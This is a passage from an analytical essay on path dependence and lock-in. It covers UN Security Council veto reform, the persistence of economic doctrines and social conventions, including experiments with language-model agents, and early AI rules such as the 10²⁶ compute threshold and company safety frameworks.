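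The change weakened the permanent members' position somewhat. A decision had needed seven votes out of 11 and now needed nine out of 15, according to the UN's note *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*. When the five agreed, they now needed the votes of four elected members instead of two. The elected members could also reach the required majority without any permanent member voting in favour, which had been impossible when there were only six of them. But each of the five could still stop any decision. Even the opponents gave way, probably because refusing to ratify would have offended dozens of new states whose support both sides wanted in the Cold War.

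The UN also enlarged its Economic and Social Council, from 18 members to 27 in 1965 and to 54 in 1973. Article 108 applied to these amendments too, so it doesn't block every change. No state has a veto in that council, so the permanent members had much less to protect.

Hosli and Dörfler think that the UN's growth has itself made reform harder. They calculate that if every state voted by coin toss, the chance of at least two-thirds voting yes would be 1.2 per cent with 51 members. They give 0.000002 per cent for 193 members, but that seems to be a probability printed as a percentage. The correct figure is about 0.00017 per cent, or one in 600,000.

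This result depends on the assumption that each state is equally likely to vote yes or no. If each state independently had a 75 per cent chance of voting yes, growth from 51 members to 193 would raise the chance of a two-thirds majority from about 93 per cent to more than 99. Hosli and Dörfler acknowledge that real states vote yes more than half the time and often vote in groups. In 1963 growth clearly helped, because the new members wanted more seats.

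### Sixty years of proposals

In 1997 Razali Ismail, then president of the Assembly, proposed adding five permanent members without a veto. Members discussed several rival plans at the UN's 2005 summit, but the Assembly did not vote on any of them. It agreed in 2008 to begin intergovernmental negotiations and has renewed them every year since.

On 28 July 2026, the United Nations General Assembly again renewed its talks on Security Council reform. India's delegate complained that after 17 rounds there was "no liberation in sight". Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, known as the Group of Four, want permanent seats for themselves. They counted 119 states that support adding both permanent and elected members, which is a majority but ten short of the 129 needed for an amendment.

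Even the supporters of new permanent seats haven't agreed on a single plan. African states put forward a model in April 2026 and want at least two permanent seats, with a veto for as long as the veto exists. India holds the same view of the veto and calls permanent members without it "second-class", according to ETV Bharat's *New UNSC Permanent Members Without Veto Would Be 'Second-Class'* (2026). Uniting for Consensus, which includes Italy and Pakistan, opposes new permanent seats for individual countries. The diplomats chairing the talks have suggested that the Assembly elect countries to "fixed regional seats" for longer, renewable terms. India regards these as merely a better kind of elected seat.

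Pakistan argues that more vetoes would bring more paralysis (Geo News, *'Institutional paralysis'*, 2026). By Tsebelis's reasoning, that depends on the issue. Where the United States and Russia want opposite things and India's position is between theirs, an Indian veto would change nothing. But it could block a decision on Kashmir, the territory that India and Pakistan dispute, even if all five current permanent members agreed on it.

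The permanent members also have reasons to resist an enlargement that creates no new vetoes. According to a 2007 American diplomatic cable quoted by Hosli and Dörfler, the United States usually starts with six votes, its own and those of European allies, and has to find three more. Under the Group of Four's 2005 plan, the Council would have 25 members and a decision would need 14 votes. American diplomats expected to rely on Japan and, to a lesser degree, Germany, which would give the United States eight votes and leave it six to find.

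The Egyptian news site El Balad reports that Russia supports more seats for Asia, Africa and Latin America but insists that reform must not reduce the permanent members' privileges. China said in October 2026 that it was too early to negotiate over a single text or set deadlines because states had not reached a clear consensus, according to Global Times' *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026). That consensus would have to include both India and Pakistan, so reaching it could take a very long time.

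No permanent member has had to block an enlargement of the Council since 1965, because the General Assembly has not adopted a plan for one. The immediate obstacle is disagreement among the other 188 states, but the veto may contribute to that disagreement. A government has little reason to make concessions to its rivals for a plan that the United States, Russia or China may then refuse to ratify. The permanent members can also publicly support reform while leaving others to obstruct it. The negotiating record alone doesn't show how much each obstacle matters. If the Assembly adopted a plan by a two-thirds majority, as it did in 1963, the five would have to show whether they would block it.

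### Changes that needed no amendment

Governments have changed how the Council works without changing the text of the Charter. Read literally, the requirement for "concurring votes" means that a permanent member can defeat a proposal by abstaining. But since 1946 the Council has not treated abstention as a veto, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971. The practice lets a permanent member allow a decision to pass without endorsing it. The five permanent members had little reason to object, since they all kept the power to vote no.

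In 1971 the Republic of China lost China's seat on the Security Council even though it had a veto. It had kept the seat after the Communists took the mainland in 1949 and it retreated to Taiwan. It could have vetoed an amendment to the Charter, and also its own expulsion, because the General Assembly can expel a member only if the Council recommends it. But the Assembly treated the matter as a dispute over who represented an existing member, which it could settle without the Council, and voted by 76 to 35 to recognise the government in Beijing.

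When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, President Boris Yeltsin informed the UN that Russia, with the support of other former Soviet republics, would continue the Soviet membership, including the Council seat. No member formally objected, and Russia took the seat. Article 23 of the UN Charter still names "The Republic of China" and "the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics".

In April 2022 the General Assembly decided to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto. This added a new layer on top of the old rule, as Congress did with American health insurance. The Assembly had held 21 such debates by late October 2026. The one on 1 October concerned a veto by China and Russia over a panel of experts on sanctions against Iran, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). The debates make governments explain themselves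 in public, but the Assembly can't overturn a veto, and the permanent members still use it.

### Is the veto path dependent?

Hosli and Dörfler say they can identify "an increasing returns process" for the permanent members, because they would lose a great deal from reform. But path dependence in the narrow sense requires this loss to grow the longer they hold the veto, not just to be large. Rixen and Viola (2015), in *Putting path dependence in its place*, also require the feedback to come from the institution itself (endogeneity).

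Britain and France may well value their permanent seats more than they did in 1945, because they have lost their empires and much of their relative power. The veto didn't cause these losses, so this is not feedback from the institution. Experience is a more plausible source of feedback, because permanent members build up knowledge of the Council's business while elected members leave after two years. This probably makes a permanent seat more useful over time.

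The permanent members have gained an advantage from eighty years of experience, but they don't need it to keep the veto. Under Article 108, any of them can block an amendment by refusing to ratify it, just as it could when the Charter came into force. If the article required only the support of two-thirds of all members, a majority of that size could remove the veto despite the permanent members' experience. The amendment rule is therefore enough to explain why they can keep the veto, which makes this a case of lock-in without path dependence in the narrow sense.

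History still explains which states benefit, since a conference held in 1925 or 1975 would probably have chosen different permanent members, who could then have protected themselves in the same way. The five governments had a decisive advantage as soon as the Charter came into force, whereas in Arthur's model a small early lead has to grow before it becomes decisive.

It is harder to say whether the result is a remediable inefficiency. The founders knew that the absence of the United States had weakened the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, and the great powers might not all have joined the UN without the veto. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) notes that a larger Council might be more representative without working any better. Even a plan that made the world better off overall would fail unless every permanent member expected to gain from it or found refusal too embarrassing.

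Reformers can also get round an amendment rule by starting again under a new one. The first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, could be changed only if all thirteen states agreed. The convention of 1787 wrote a replacement that would take effect among the ratifying states once nine had accepted it. UN members could likewise found a new organisation, but it would be of little use unless most other states joined, and countries that left early would give up their place in a body to which nearly every state belongs. This coordination effect probably became stronger as the UN grew from 51 members to 193. Increasing returns to membership therefore make it harder for states to escape the veto by leaving, although the veto doesn't need those returns to survive inside the UN.

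## Economic doctrines and social conventions, or whether ideas lock in

A government has much to lose by leaving the United Nations, but a citizen can stop believing in the UN without losing anything or getting anyone's consent. Dropping an idea doesn't require writing off a factory or buying out a contract, so anyone can do it overnight. If ideas lock in, something other than equipment or legal obligations must keep them in place.

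Most of the mechanisms that hold technologies and institutions in place could in principle work on ideas too. Economists who have spent twenty years mastering a doctrine are more productive with it than with a rival. Some ideas are useful mainly because other people hold them, which is a coordination effect. People whose jobs or reputations rest on an idea have an interest in defending it. A parliament can also write an idea into a law that is hard to amend. Finally, people use their ideas to judge the evidence against those ideas, a source of persistence that railways lack.

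### Beliefs that filter the evidence

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how part of the world works, which she uses to predict the effects of her actions. Denzau and North (1994), in *Shared Mental Models*, argue that learning makes such models path dependent, first in individual ideas, then in ideologies and finally in institutions. Poor results can therefore last a long time. They also argue that under real uncertainty people act partly on myths, dogmas and "half-baked" theories, whereas standard economics assumes that people know their own interests and act on them.

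Pierson draws on the same research to explain how this happens. People fit confirming information into their "mental maps" and filter out information that contradicts them. Suppose an official thinks the odds are 2 to 1 that a policy works, and each favourable report doubles the odds while each unfavourable one halves them. After five reports of each kind, she is back at 2 to 1 if she counts them all, but at 8 to 1 if she overlooks two of the unfavourable ones. A colleague who starts at 2 to 1 against the policy and overlooks two of the favourable reports ends at 8 to 1 against. The two officials received the same ten reports and now disagree more than before.

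An official who filters reports this way, overlooking 40 per cent of the unfavourable ones, will still lose confidence if more than 62.5 per cent of all reports are unfavourable. Filtering can therefore preserve a belief when the evidence is mixed, as it often is in politics, but if the belief keeps failing badly, filtering only delays its abandonment.

Pierson adds that forming a view of politics takes a lot of effort at the start, and that people share their views with others, who then expect them to keep those views. He concludes that basic political outlooks are generally tenacious and path dependent. Both mechanisms are plausible, but tenacity alone doesn't show that they are the cause. A belief can also last because the evidence keeps supporting it, as with the belief that winter is colder than summer.

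In *The Path-Dependency of an Idea* (2004), the political scientist Robert Cox argued that the idea of a distinct Scandinavian welfare model was path-dependent. People still spoke of the model even though Scandinavian governments had reformed their welfare programmes considerably. Cox attributed this to people's attachment to the model's values, such as solidarity and benefits for everyone, which led politicians to present their reforms as consistent with it.

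It isn't clear how much the idea kept policies in place. Christensen (1997), in *The Scandinavian Welfare State*, reviewed five books on the region and found no basis for talking about a single Scandinavian model, because policies differed between countries and between sectors within each country. He attributed the persistence of policies to each country's institutional history. If he is right, the shared idea may have lasted because it was loose enough to fit many different policies.

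The idea is also hard to separate from the programmes. *Path‐Dependent Danish Welfare Reforms* reports that Danish reforms in the 1980s and 1990s followed the existing policy path, and draws on both institutions and ideas to explain why. A Dane who believes in universal benefits also receives them, so she has two reasons to vote for them. A better test is a case where experts kept their beliefs while the government changed its policy.

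### Britain's change of economic doctrine

Britain in the 1970s was such a case. For most of the period after 1945, its governments followed the ideas of John Maynard Keynes, who thought that private economies were unstable and that governments should adjust taxes and spending to keep people in work. Monetarists thought that private economies were fairly stable, that inflation came from letting the money supply grow too fast, and that unemployment would settle at a "natural rate" regardless of taxes and spending.

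Hall (1993), in *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, calls each of these doctrines a policy paradigm. A paradigm defines the goals of policy, the instruments that can achieve them, and the problems policymakers are trying to solve. Officials take much of it for granted, so they find it hard to question. Hall borrowed the idea from Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, and used it to distinguish three orders of policy change.

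| Order of change | What changes | British example | Who led it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The settings of existing instruments | Yearly adjustments to taxes and interest rates | Treasury officials |
| Second | The instruments themselves | Cash limits on departments' spending, introduced in 1976 | Senior Treasury officials |
| Third | The goals, along with instruments and settings | Low inflation replaced low unemployment as the main goal after 1979 | Politicians and journalists |

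Officials could make many smaller changes without reaching the third order. In 1971, for example, the Bank of England began to control lending mainly through interest rates rather than fixed limits. The money supply grew by 60 per cent in 1972–73, and the government brought back limits of a different kind. Hall calls the experiment "something of a minor disaster", but officials responded by looking for a better instrument while keeping the same goal.

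Policymakers working within the Keynesian paradigm could neither predict nor explain why inflation and unemployment rose together, because they had relied on the Phillips curve, a relationship in which one falls as the other rises. Hall calls such events anomalies, and they led to a series of policy mistakes. In March 1974 the Treasury supported higher taxes on companies because it had misjudged the effect of the rise in oil prices, and it had to offer those companies emergency relief that autumn. In 1976 an attempt to lower the pound slightly set off a run on the currency, and the government had to borrow from the International Monetary Fund.

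Governments responded by stretching the Keynesian paradigm to include incomes policies, which limited pay rises to hold down inflation and required years of painful negotiation with the unions. Keynesian policy had appealed partly because it let governments manage the economy without interfering in individual wages and prices, and incomes policies took away that advantage.

The Treasury then lost its near-monopoly on economic advice. Members of Parliament forced the government to release the Treasury's secret economic model, new research institutes opened, and newspapers and City firms published more economic analysis. Monetarism was the most fully developed alternative and had substantial support among American economists. Its main British rival came from a Cambridge group that lost credibility in 1975–76, when its predictions about budget deficits and trade proved wrong.

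Journalists and politicians, rather than economists, brought monetarism into government in Britain. Its advocates were journalists such as William Rees-Mogg and Samuel Brittan, and politicians, above all Margaret Thatcher and Keith Joseph. Hall reports that British economists remained overwhelmingly Keynesian, and that government economists were almost as Keynesian in 1979 as in 1970. Monetarism suited Conservatives who already wanted lower public spending and weaker unions, but Hall thinks the collapse of incomes policy in the winter of 1979 did more than monetarism to win them that year's election.

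Once in office, Thatcher filled the main economic committees of her cabinet with supporters of monetarism and appointed a monetarist from outside the civil service as the Treasury's chief economic adviser. She also promoted sympathetic, or at least compliant, officials. By 1982 the routines of the Treasury and the Bank of England reflected the monetarist paradigm.

### Whether beliefs or institutions did the holding

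Keynesian policy ended while most economists still believed in it, so their beliefs had not been holding it in place. The Treasury's control over forecasts and advice had protected the policy, as had ministers' willingness to defer to the Treasury. Repeated failures weakened that deference, and an election then brought in a prime minister who could replace the advisers.

Beliefs may still have mattered. Hall compares Thatcher with Edward Heath, who became prime minister in 1970. Both were Conservatives who had promised lower inflation, lower taxes and a smaller role for the state, and both faced a recession and strong pressure to stimulate the economy. Heath gave in. Hall argues that Thatcher could resist because she had an alternative economic theory, monetarism, and Heath had none. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only two cases, which differ in other ways. Thatcher had seen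 what happened to Heath, as Hall acknowledges, and the unions had become less popular in the meantime.

The monetarists' instruments did not last long. The Bank of England resisted a plan for tighter control of the money supply because the plan would have taken away its control of short-term interest rates. When the money supply targets proved unworkable, Bank and Treasury officials persuaded ministers to look at other indicators, and by 1985 the government had all but given up strict targets. But low inflation remained the main goal, and in 1998 Parliament wrote it into law as an objective of the Bank.

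Pemberton and Oliver argue in *Learning and change in 20th-century British economic policy* that a paradigm can fail without being completely replaced, and that a battle of ideas among administrators can matter as much as a political struggle. The retreat from money targets fits their argument well.

Blyth (2013), in *Paradigms and Paradox*, objects that Hall's framework uses two different logics of learning. In one, which Blyth calls "Bayesian", people revise their beliefs as evidence comes in. In the other, rival paradigms lead people to interpret the same evidence differently, so someone with authority has to decide what counts as a failure. The 2008 financial crisis suggests that a large failure is not enough by itself to change a paradigm. Britain's response was a second-order change in Hall's terms, because the Bank of England adopted a new instrument, buying government bonds with newly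 created money, but the government kept the inflation target at 2 per cent.

Hall's evidence therefore supports a modest claim about path dependence. Officials trained within the Keynesian paradigm and designed their routines around it, which probably made it easier to keep using. Hall doesn't measure whether the paradigm became harder to abandon each year. Historians also can't observe what would have happened in Britain if inflation had stayed low in the 1970s. Experimenters can avoid this problem by creating several small societies that all start the same way.

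### Forty-eight songs and eight worlds

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to listen to, rate and download. One group chose independently, and its downloads served as the measure of each song's quality. The experimenters divided the other participants at random among eight "worlds". These participants could see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song, and the counts in every world started at zero.

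They ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, participants who could see the counts got a single list with the most popular song at the top.

In both versions, popular songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than among people choosing independently. A song's success also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in the second version. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

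The experiment is good evidence that early choices can affect which of several decent options becomes popular. It is weaker evidence about why the effect was larger in the second version, because people may click on whatever is at the top of a list. It also doesn't show lock-in, because each person took part only once and never had to decide whether to give up an old favourite.

In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the experimenters showed some people false counts that made the least popular songs look the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real. But the very best songs eventually recovered, so false popularity alone could not keep an option unpopular when people liked it much better.

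Listeners gain little from choosing the same song as everyone else, but a word or a greeting is useful only if other people use it too.

### How many people it takes to overturn a convention

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players were paired at random and each typed a name for a picture of a face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody knew how large the group was or what other pairs had chosen, yet every group quickly settled on one name.

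The experimenters then added confederates who always used a new name. In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the players, and on average only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, the confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and in all five most of the other players switched to the new name. In one case, a single extra confederate was enough to turn failure into success. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent of its group, so the tipping point was between 21 and 25 per cent.

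A simple model explains why there is such a sharp threshold. Suppose each ordinary player remembers the names her last 12 partners used and picks the more common one, tossing a coin if there is a tie. Let C be the share of players who are confederates and s the share of all players currently using the new name. If f(s) is the chance that a player's memory leads her to pick the new name, then s settles where

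s = C + (1 − C) f(s).

When C is 20 per cent, the equation has a solution with s at about 21 per cent. Fewer than 2 per cent of ordinary players are using the new name at any time, and they soon switch back. When C is 25 per cent, the only solution has almost everyone using the new name, because each convert makes it more likely that others will meet the name often enough to switch. The low solution disappears when C reaches about 24.2 per cent, close to the 24.3 per cent that Centola and colleagues found in simulations of large groups.

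The threshold depends on memory, because people who remember more past encounters are harder to convert. In the simulations, though, the tipping point stayed well below 50 per cent even with memories of more than 100 encounters. Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not a universal figure, partly because people in the real world can be emotionally attached to a convention. Adding a bias towards the established name to their model raised the threshold only slightly, but the experiment couldn't test this because its players had no such attachment.

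Conventions can also survive after they become harmful. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, people's preferences shifted gradually, so each player had to weigh what they would gain by abandoning a norm against what they would lose by being out of step with the others. Many groups kept the old norm after it began to make them worse off. By contrast, the players in Hossain and Morgan's platform experiment never got stuck on the inferior option. Whether a group gets stuck therefore seems to depend on how much people lose by moving first.

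### Conventions among language models

Human players bring habits and feelings into a laboratory. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar naming game with agents that were each driven by a large language model (LLM). In the main version, 24 agents met in random pairs and each picked one of ten letters. Each agent's instructions listed its last five encounters and offered a reward for matching its partner's choice, but didn't mention that the agent belonged to a group.

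Every population settled on a single letter. With three of the four models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this took about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some letters won more often than others, even with models whose agents had shown no detectable preference in their first choice. To find out why, the experimenters looked at games with only two letters. In a game with M and Q, an agent that had failed to match twice, with the letters in a particular order, next chose M 85 per cent of the time. When the experimenters swapped the letters in that history, the agent chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Asymmetries like this appeared by the third encounter and grew as agents kept meeting the favoured letter.

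Committed minorities could also overturn these conventions, and they could be smaller when the established letter was one the population tended not to favour. In populations of one model, Llama 3.1, agents sometimes abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed minority. As in Arthur's model, a strong enough preference can outweigh the incentive to coordinate.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models, when asked, always described a game between two players. The best strategy in that game is to repeat whatever worked first. If agents in a large population always did this, different pairs would stick to different letters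 and the population would never agree. Flint Ashery and colleagues also pointed out that a memorised script wouldn't explain why a minority can reverse the outcome.

The reply makes it unlikely that the models were reciting a known result, although training may have taught them that repeating a successful choice is sensible. These agents had no careers or reputations to protect and remembered only five encounters. The experiment therefore shows that coordination alone can create a convention and usually sustain it, but not how firmly people hold ideas on which their livelihoods depend.

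### After a leading scientist dies

Scientists' careers do depend on ideas. The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins mainly because its opponents eventually die. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research, and compared their fields with similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive.

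After a leading scientist died, her former collaborators published much less in the field, while people who had never worked with her published about 8 per cent more. Many of them came from other fields and drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

Few of the scientists were editing journals or sitting on funding panels when they died, so they can't have kept most outsiders away by rejecting their work. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure in her field. Fewer outsiders entered when the field was close-knit or when her collaborators controlled funding and publication.

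This is stronger causal evidence than Hall's comparison of two prime ministers, because the timing of a death usually has little to do with the state of a field. But an increase of 8 per cent is modest, and it measures who publishes rather than what anyone believes. The newcomers may have studied new questions without showing that the old answers were wrong. The results suggest that a leading scientist's presence slows change in her field but doesn't stop it.

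### Which ideas stick

Ideas persist when people must share them to act together. In a game where players have to agree on a name for a face, a player who thinks of a better name gains nothing by using it alone, and the same is true of a technical term or a unit of measurement. She can change her mind about the current name at any time and still have to use it. Such an idea can survive even if nobody likes it, but it can also disappear quickly when enough people switch together.

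Ideas tied to careers last for a different reason, which is that experts have spent years working with them. British economists kept their Keynesian views through a decade of policy failures, and outsiders avoided fields dominated by a famous scientist. A committed minority has less effect here, because experts can't recover those years by agreeing with the newcomers. Change usually requires new people, who may arrive when experts retire or when someone with power appoints them, as in Thatcher's Treasury.

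An idea written into rules can outlast the people who believed in it. Bank of England officials don't need to be monetarists to pursue low inflation, since the law gives them that objective. Parliament could change the law with an ordinary majority, so this is a fairly weak form of lock-in. An idea in a treaty that can be amended only by unanimous consent would be much harder to remove.

Only people's reluctance to notice contrary evidence protects an opinion with none of these supports, and such an opinion can disappear within a few years if events keep contradicting it. It therefore matters a great deal whether an early idea about governing AI stays in essays or enters the law. The use of computing power as a rough measure of a model's danger has already entered the law.

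## Early AI rules from 2023 to 2026 as a test

Studies of lasting institutions tend to miss the ones that disappeared. The first rules for advanced AI models are recent enough to follow from the start, so we can count the failures too.

### What a compute threshold measures

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 6 × 10²⁵, operations.

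Regulators wanted to know which models might be dangerous before anyone had built them or could test them. At that stage, a developer knows roughly how much computing it is about to buy for training, and larger training runs had generally produced more capable models.

President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report to the government (Federal Register, 2023). It told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models this covered, and set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations only "until such technical conditions are defined". The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and a separate one applied to computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days.

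President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. By then the European Union had set its own threshold in the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks. The model in the example above would exceed the European threshold but not the American one.

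### How 10²⁶ came back

The stopgap number outlived the order. It returned in three state laws, a failed state bill and a bill in Congress.

| Rule | Limit in operations | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | In force |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
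| New York RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | 10²⁶ | Signed, with audits from 2028 |
| Utah HB 286, 2026 | 10²⁶ | Failed, but its sponsor plans to reintroduce it |
| FRONTIER Act, US House of Representatives, 2026 | 10²⁶ | Not passed |

California's law applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", the same phrase as in Biden's order. The total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Every developer of such a model must publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

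Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) repealed the original article and replaced it with one very like California's. Both states' legislatures even praise their "remarkable public and private universities". Illinois used the same limit and revenue figure, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* names California's law as the model for the Illinois law.

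### Copying, coordination and industry preference

The shared wording leaves no doubt that states copied one another, but New York did not get its number from SB 53. The original New York State Senate bill already used 10²⁶ and also required the computing to have cost more than $100 million. Legislators passed it in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. The two states most likely took the number from Biden's order or from earlier bills that had borrowed it. When New York rewrote its law, it dropped the cost condition and its definition of "critical harm", which started at 100 people killed or seriously injured, while California's "catastrophic risk" starts at more than 50. New York kept 10²⁶ because both states' texts already used it.

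Coordination is a better explanation than copying for why New York gave up wording that its legislature had already approved. These laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, so a large company has to comply with all of them, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* suggests that aligning them may make compliance easier. Each state that adopts California's definitions also gives the next state more reason to adopt them, because lawyers, officials and developers already know them. This is the closest AI rules have come so far to increasing returns.

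The effect is weak compared with that of a railway gauge. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and the Illinois bill allow 72 hours, but a company can meet the shorter deadline everywhere. It can also obey both the European and American thresholds, which may be why neither has displaced the other.

Industry preference had more influence on the duties than on the number. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, but the governor vetoed it (Goodwin, 2025, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*). The bill would have required operators of computing clusters to check their customers' identities and be able to shut down resources used to train an advanced model, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. SB 53 mainly required disclosure. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed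 "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). At a debate that December, the head of a technology industry association also asked for one consistent national standard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Large developers evidently prefer one set of disclosure rules to fifty, but they have little reason to care whether the limit is 10²⁶ or half that, since their biggest models would be covered either way. Smaller developers might care more, but few of them have reached the limit. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ today, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Few companies have reason to oppose the limit while it affects so few of them, so its survival until now is poor evidence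 that it will survive when it affects many.

Changing the number would also be fairly easy. California could do it with an ordinary law, and SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. But the department must consider similar thresholds elsewhere, so every other rule that uses 10²⁶ gives it another reason to keep the number.

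Congress could make the number harder to change. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would adopt 10²⁶ and stop states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. One of its two sponsors has since proposed letting more protective state laws stand. Without that change, a state that found a better measure could not use it for those duties.

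### Why compute has become a weaker guide

Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, performance that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would have taken only about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the European limit. The estimate is uncertain, but even at the slow end of its range, a halving every 14 months, the figure would be about 1.7 × 10²⁵.

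One example is V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, came close to OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests in January 2025. Even within one company, more compute doesn't always mean a better model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than the less capable GPT-4.5.

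Training compute also excludes the computing a model uses to answer a question. Reasoning models can often do better on hard problems by computing for longer, but that extra computing doesn't count toward the legal total.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, is a further known weakness of the threshold, because the new model can acquire much of the older one's ability with far less training. New York's original bill covered models distilled from a frontier model even if they fell below the threshold, but the state dropped that clause when it aligned its law with California's. The state laws also cover only models designed for general use and don't repeat the lower threshold that Biden's order set for biological models, so they leave out specialised biological models.

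Compute can still be useful as a first filter for deciding which models need closer examination, as Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds*. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that a developer can apply before training starts, the last of which a test of a finished model can't meet.

At the federal level, Trump's order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register, instead lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director can respond to new methods faster than a legislature can, but outsiders have less information. Nolan (2026) reported that August, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, that the administration had not published the rules it discussed with the largest companies.

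### Company safety policies and the pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy described dangerous capabilities, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards Anthropic would need before training or releasing a model with those capabilities. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would pause.

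OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The frameworks used different names and categories but the same format, in which a developer sets capability thresholds, tests its models against them and ties safeguards to each threshold. Also in May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish policies of this kind. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 companies that had published one.

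California then turned the format into a legal requirement. In SB 53, the legislature calls these frameworks an existing "industry best practice" but finds that not every developer reports enough. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to make years of voluntary commitments enforceable. A large developer must explain how it sets thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside evaluators, and must comply with what it publishes. It still chooses most of the content, and it can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

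Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It added regular risk reports and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", but dropped the promise to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. California's law, which was already in force, protects the public's right to see the policy but doesn't protect any particular promise in it.

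The promise had become harder to keep. In 2023 Anthropic's models were well short of most of the capabilities it described, so a pause was a remote possibility. As models approached the thresholds, Anthropic could have lost customers and researchers to its rivals if it paused and they did not. A southern railway faced a similar problem if it changed its gauge before its neighbours did. OpenAI had given itself comparable flexibility in April 2025, when it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

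One reasonable argument for the change is that a pause may do little for safety if the more careful developers stop and the others don't. But the same argument was available in 2023, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic made the promise and then withdrew it. Anthropic probably withdrew it because it now has more to lose from a pause. By contrast, publishing a framework gets easier with practice, and a large developer that stopped publishing one would now be breaking the law. Anthropic can still choose to pause, but its policy no longer commits it to do so when it would have the most to lose.

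### The European delay and the White House accord

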